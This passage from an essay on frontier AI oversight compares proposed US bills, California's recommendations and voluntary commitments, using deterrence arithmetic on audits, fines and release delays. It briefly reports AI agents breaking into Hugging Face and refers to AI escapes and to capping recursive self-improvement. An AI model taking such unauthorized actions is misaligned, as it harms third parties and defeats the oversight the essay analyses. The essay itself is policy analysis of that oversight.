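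No way of dividing the audits makes up for a penalty as small as $1 million. With that penalty, the mixed plan deters only violations that gain a developer less than about $207,000. A law can also make cheating unprofitable by blocking a release before the developer gains anything from it, and some proposals now before legislators would do this.

### Five proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider, none close to becoming law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds California's latest recommendations and the voluntary commitments companies have already made.

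| Proposal | Who checks | Assumption about honesty | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, before the government approves a release | Any developer might release an unsafe model | Every developer with a model awaiting approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A developer could fool an occasional visitor | Every developer covered, and the agency that has to find the evaluators |
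| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers licensed by the government | Most developers will judge risks fairly if they must publish and someone checks | The largest developers |
| California's recommendations | Independent verifiers, using state standards | Companies that write their own rules will write easy ones | All AI developers, and the smallest most in proportion |
| Voluntary commitments | Auditors whom the company hires | Nearly all developers are honest, and the rest fear exposure | The companies that join |

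### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Suppose reviewers examine every release and notice skipped tests 60% of the time. A strategic developer that skips tests gains $50 million the other 40% of the time, or $20 million on average. A rejection deters the developer if it costs more than $33 million. The $10 billion developer described earlier loses about $5.5 million in sales for each day its newest model is off the market, so a rejection that delayed its release by a week would deter it even without a fine.

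This result depends on who does the reviewing. If the developer could hire a verifier that noticed skipped tests only 10% of the time, a rejection would have to cost it $450 million, or 82 days of sales. An approval law therefore needs to stop developers from choosing their verifiers.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued for such a law in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, and that only legislation could put independent monitors in every AI company. In the example, the twelfth developer is the least likely to volunteer for a monitor, so Schiff is right that a voluntary scheme would miss the company it most needs to cover.

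Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models before release. In August, Schiff himself joined other senators in criticizing that practice as unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An approval law would be an improvement only if it set the criteria and the timetable in advance.

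The timetable is the hardest part to get right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a federal evaluation before release. Its reviewers noted that developers could ship if the evaluator missed a deadline, so the rule's strength depended on the evaluator's staffing. Suppose the evaluator can finish eight of twelve releases on time. If the other four go out unreviewed, a strategic developer will apply when the queue is longest. If they have to wait, the staff shortage delays honest developers. I would make them wait only for models above a set level of capability, where a wrong release could do the most harm.

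### Evaluators inside companies: the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

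Evaluators who are present all year should notice more than visitors do. If they noticed skipped tests 80% of the time, a strategic developer would gain only $10 million on average by skipping tests, and a rejection that cost it $12.5 million, or just over two days of sales, would deter it. Placing three evaluators at each of the twelve developers would take 36 people, as many as the European Commission's evaluation unit had in August. The evaluators would need to be able to read raw test logs and know which tests were missing, and governments struggle to pay people with those skills.

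An agency with inspectors on site may still fail to act, as the Boar's Head outbreak showed. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see its problems the way the staff do. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, although developers would object that the evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals.

The draft covers more than testing. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This would penalize a careless developer even if it was never audited. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. These limits matter even for a developer that reports everything truthfully, because it may still go faster than it thinks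 wise to keep up with competitors.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argued that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Maloy stressed that the bill would bring in outsiders to check companies' work and let states such as Utah set their own safeguards. Industry groups want federal law to override state laws instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, as the leader of a campaign for this, which tech companies have lost in the Senate and in Connecticut.

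The trade group has a point about duplication, since proving to four governments that it ran the same tests makes a developer no safer than proving it to one. A shared form and set of evaluators would remove most of the duplication without cancelling stricter state rules.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but see its timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the twelfth developer skipped tests on one release every six months, it could release three untested models before an evaluator arrived. Requiring developers to keep test logs from the day the law passed would help evaluators examine those releases later.

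### Licensed verifiers: the FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a revised FRONTIER Act in the fall. It leaves developers the most freedom of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like California's second new law, it relies on independent verification organizations.

The bill's July version allowed a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce it alongside the federal attorney general. With a 21% catch probability, the penalty has to exceed $242 million to deter the twelfth developer. At the maximum fine, a single violation, such as skipping required tests, would reach that sum after 242 days, or about eight months. If the developer had also filed a false report, and a court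 counted that separately, four months would be enough. This penalty is far stronger than the states' fixed maximums, provided that a skipped test counts as a violation on every day until someone runs it, which the law should state explicitly.

Supporters of the July version argued for uniformity and flexibility. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification. In endorsements published by Capitol Releases, he argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, can.

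Competition would help if the government chose verifiers by their record of finding faults. If developers choose them, verifiers compete to be easy to work with, and the licenses the Act requires would keep out only the worst.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July version left each company to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of releasing a high-risk model, although it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt such a model. ARI also objected that the bill would permanently override state AI laws. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

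A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raised the more practical complaint that the July text gave the new office no authorized budget or hiring authority and very little power to charge fees, yet set a 180-day deadline for writing the rules. A regulator in that position could not carry out even the cross-check in the example, and the maximum fine would be irrelevant.

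Some developers want less than this. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make keeping a dangerous model off the market harder than it is now. A company can follow every rule and still lobby for weak ones, so its lobbying is poor evidence about whether it runs its tests, but it does give legislators a reason to work out for themselves what the company's proposal would deter.

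### California's November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI law, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would verify a model's safety during training, development and deployment. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, and could order a shutdown in an emergency.

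Under state standards, companies would no longer write their own rules, and honest companies would be less exposed to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Verification at every stage would cover models that a company uses only internally.

Under the recommendations, fines alone would not deter the twelfth developer unless legislators also raised the $1 million maximum. A shutdown order could cost much more. The developer that loses $5.5 million in sales a day would lose $242 million, the amount the mixed plan needs, after 44 days off the market. But the shutdown power is meant for emergencies. It is poorly suited to punishing missing paperwork, and a court would probably not let the state use it that way. A separate power to delay a release until the tests are complete would be more useful.

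Newsom argued that leaving regulation to companies amounted to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". That describes the strategic developer better than the other eleven. It is also a poor argument for applying the same standards to every AI developer, because a small company with an ordinary chatbot would face fixed costs for risks its product does not pose. The state could avoid this by writing a short standard for everyone and requiring independent verification only for the most capable models.

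Past experience suggests that legislators will cut the recommendations back. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research center's comparison covering the period up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The escapes of the following summer may have changed that. The three federal bills are stricter than anything Congress was considering a year earlier.

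### The case for voluntary commitments

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord, six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Companies can also change a promise as quickly as the technology changes. Even an audit that stays inside the company helps a careless developer find its missing tests.

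The strategic developer is harder to deter this way. Without legal penalties, it risks only its reputation, so under the mixed plan public exposure would have to cost it $242 million in lost business to deter it. An auditor that reports only to the company that hired it would not make anything public. The developer could also decline to join.

In September, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. They called the companies' recent commitments "a step forward" but complained that the companies decide how far these go. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards. Most of the signatories had already campaigned for regulation, but the arithmetic supports making audits mandatory, because an audit that a violator can refuse does not deter it.

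The federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models has a related weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not have to rely on faith in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs when they could have verifiable evidence. Voluntary schemes could provide some of that evidence by publishing which tests were run, on which model, and who checked them. Legislators could also compare these records with the results of a later compulsory regime.

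### Signs that a regime is failing

Most of the signs below also have an innocent explanation, so each is a reason to look further.

- Audits never find anything. Even if one developer cheated every year, four audits by lottery would come back clean five years in a row a third of the time. A second team can repeat an audit, or a cooperative developer can plant known faults. Auditors who really find 60% of faults would miss three planted ones in a row only 6% of the time.
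- All the reports look alike. Twelve companies with the same few law firms may just share a template, but a template also hides missing work. Spot checks on raw logs can tell the two apart.
- The agency quietly misses its quota, as the FDA did, or meets it with shorter visits. Publishing the hours spent on each audit makes the second harder to hide.
- Releases go ahead because a review deadline passed. If this happens more than once or twice a year, the regulator needs more staff or fewer models to review.
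- The law names an office, but nobody has given it a budget or the power to hire.
- Nearly every finding concerns paperwork. Auditors may be checking what is easy to check, and the regulator should look at how many raw test results they opened.
- The companies under inspection are mostly those that disclosed their own incidents. Candor may be attracting the inspectors.
- Inspectors keep recording the same fault at the same company, and no penalty follows.
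- Developers change auditors after a critical report, or one firm clears every client it has.
- The regulator first hears of serious incidents from journalists. Developers may be missing their own incidents, or may have decided that silence is safer.
- Nobody can say what counts as a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States still had no settled definition for cyber incidents four years after Congress passed a reporting law in 2022.
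- Test scores bunch just below the level that would trigger extra safeguards.
- Honest developers stop volunteering near misses. This is easy to overlook, because fewer reports can look like fewer accidents.
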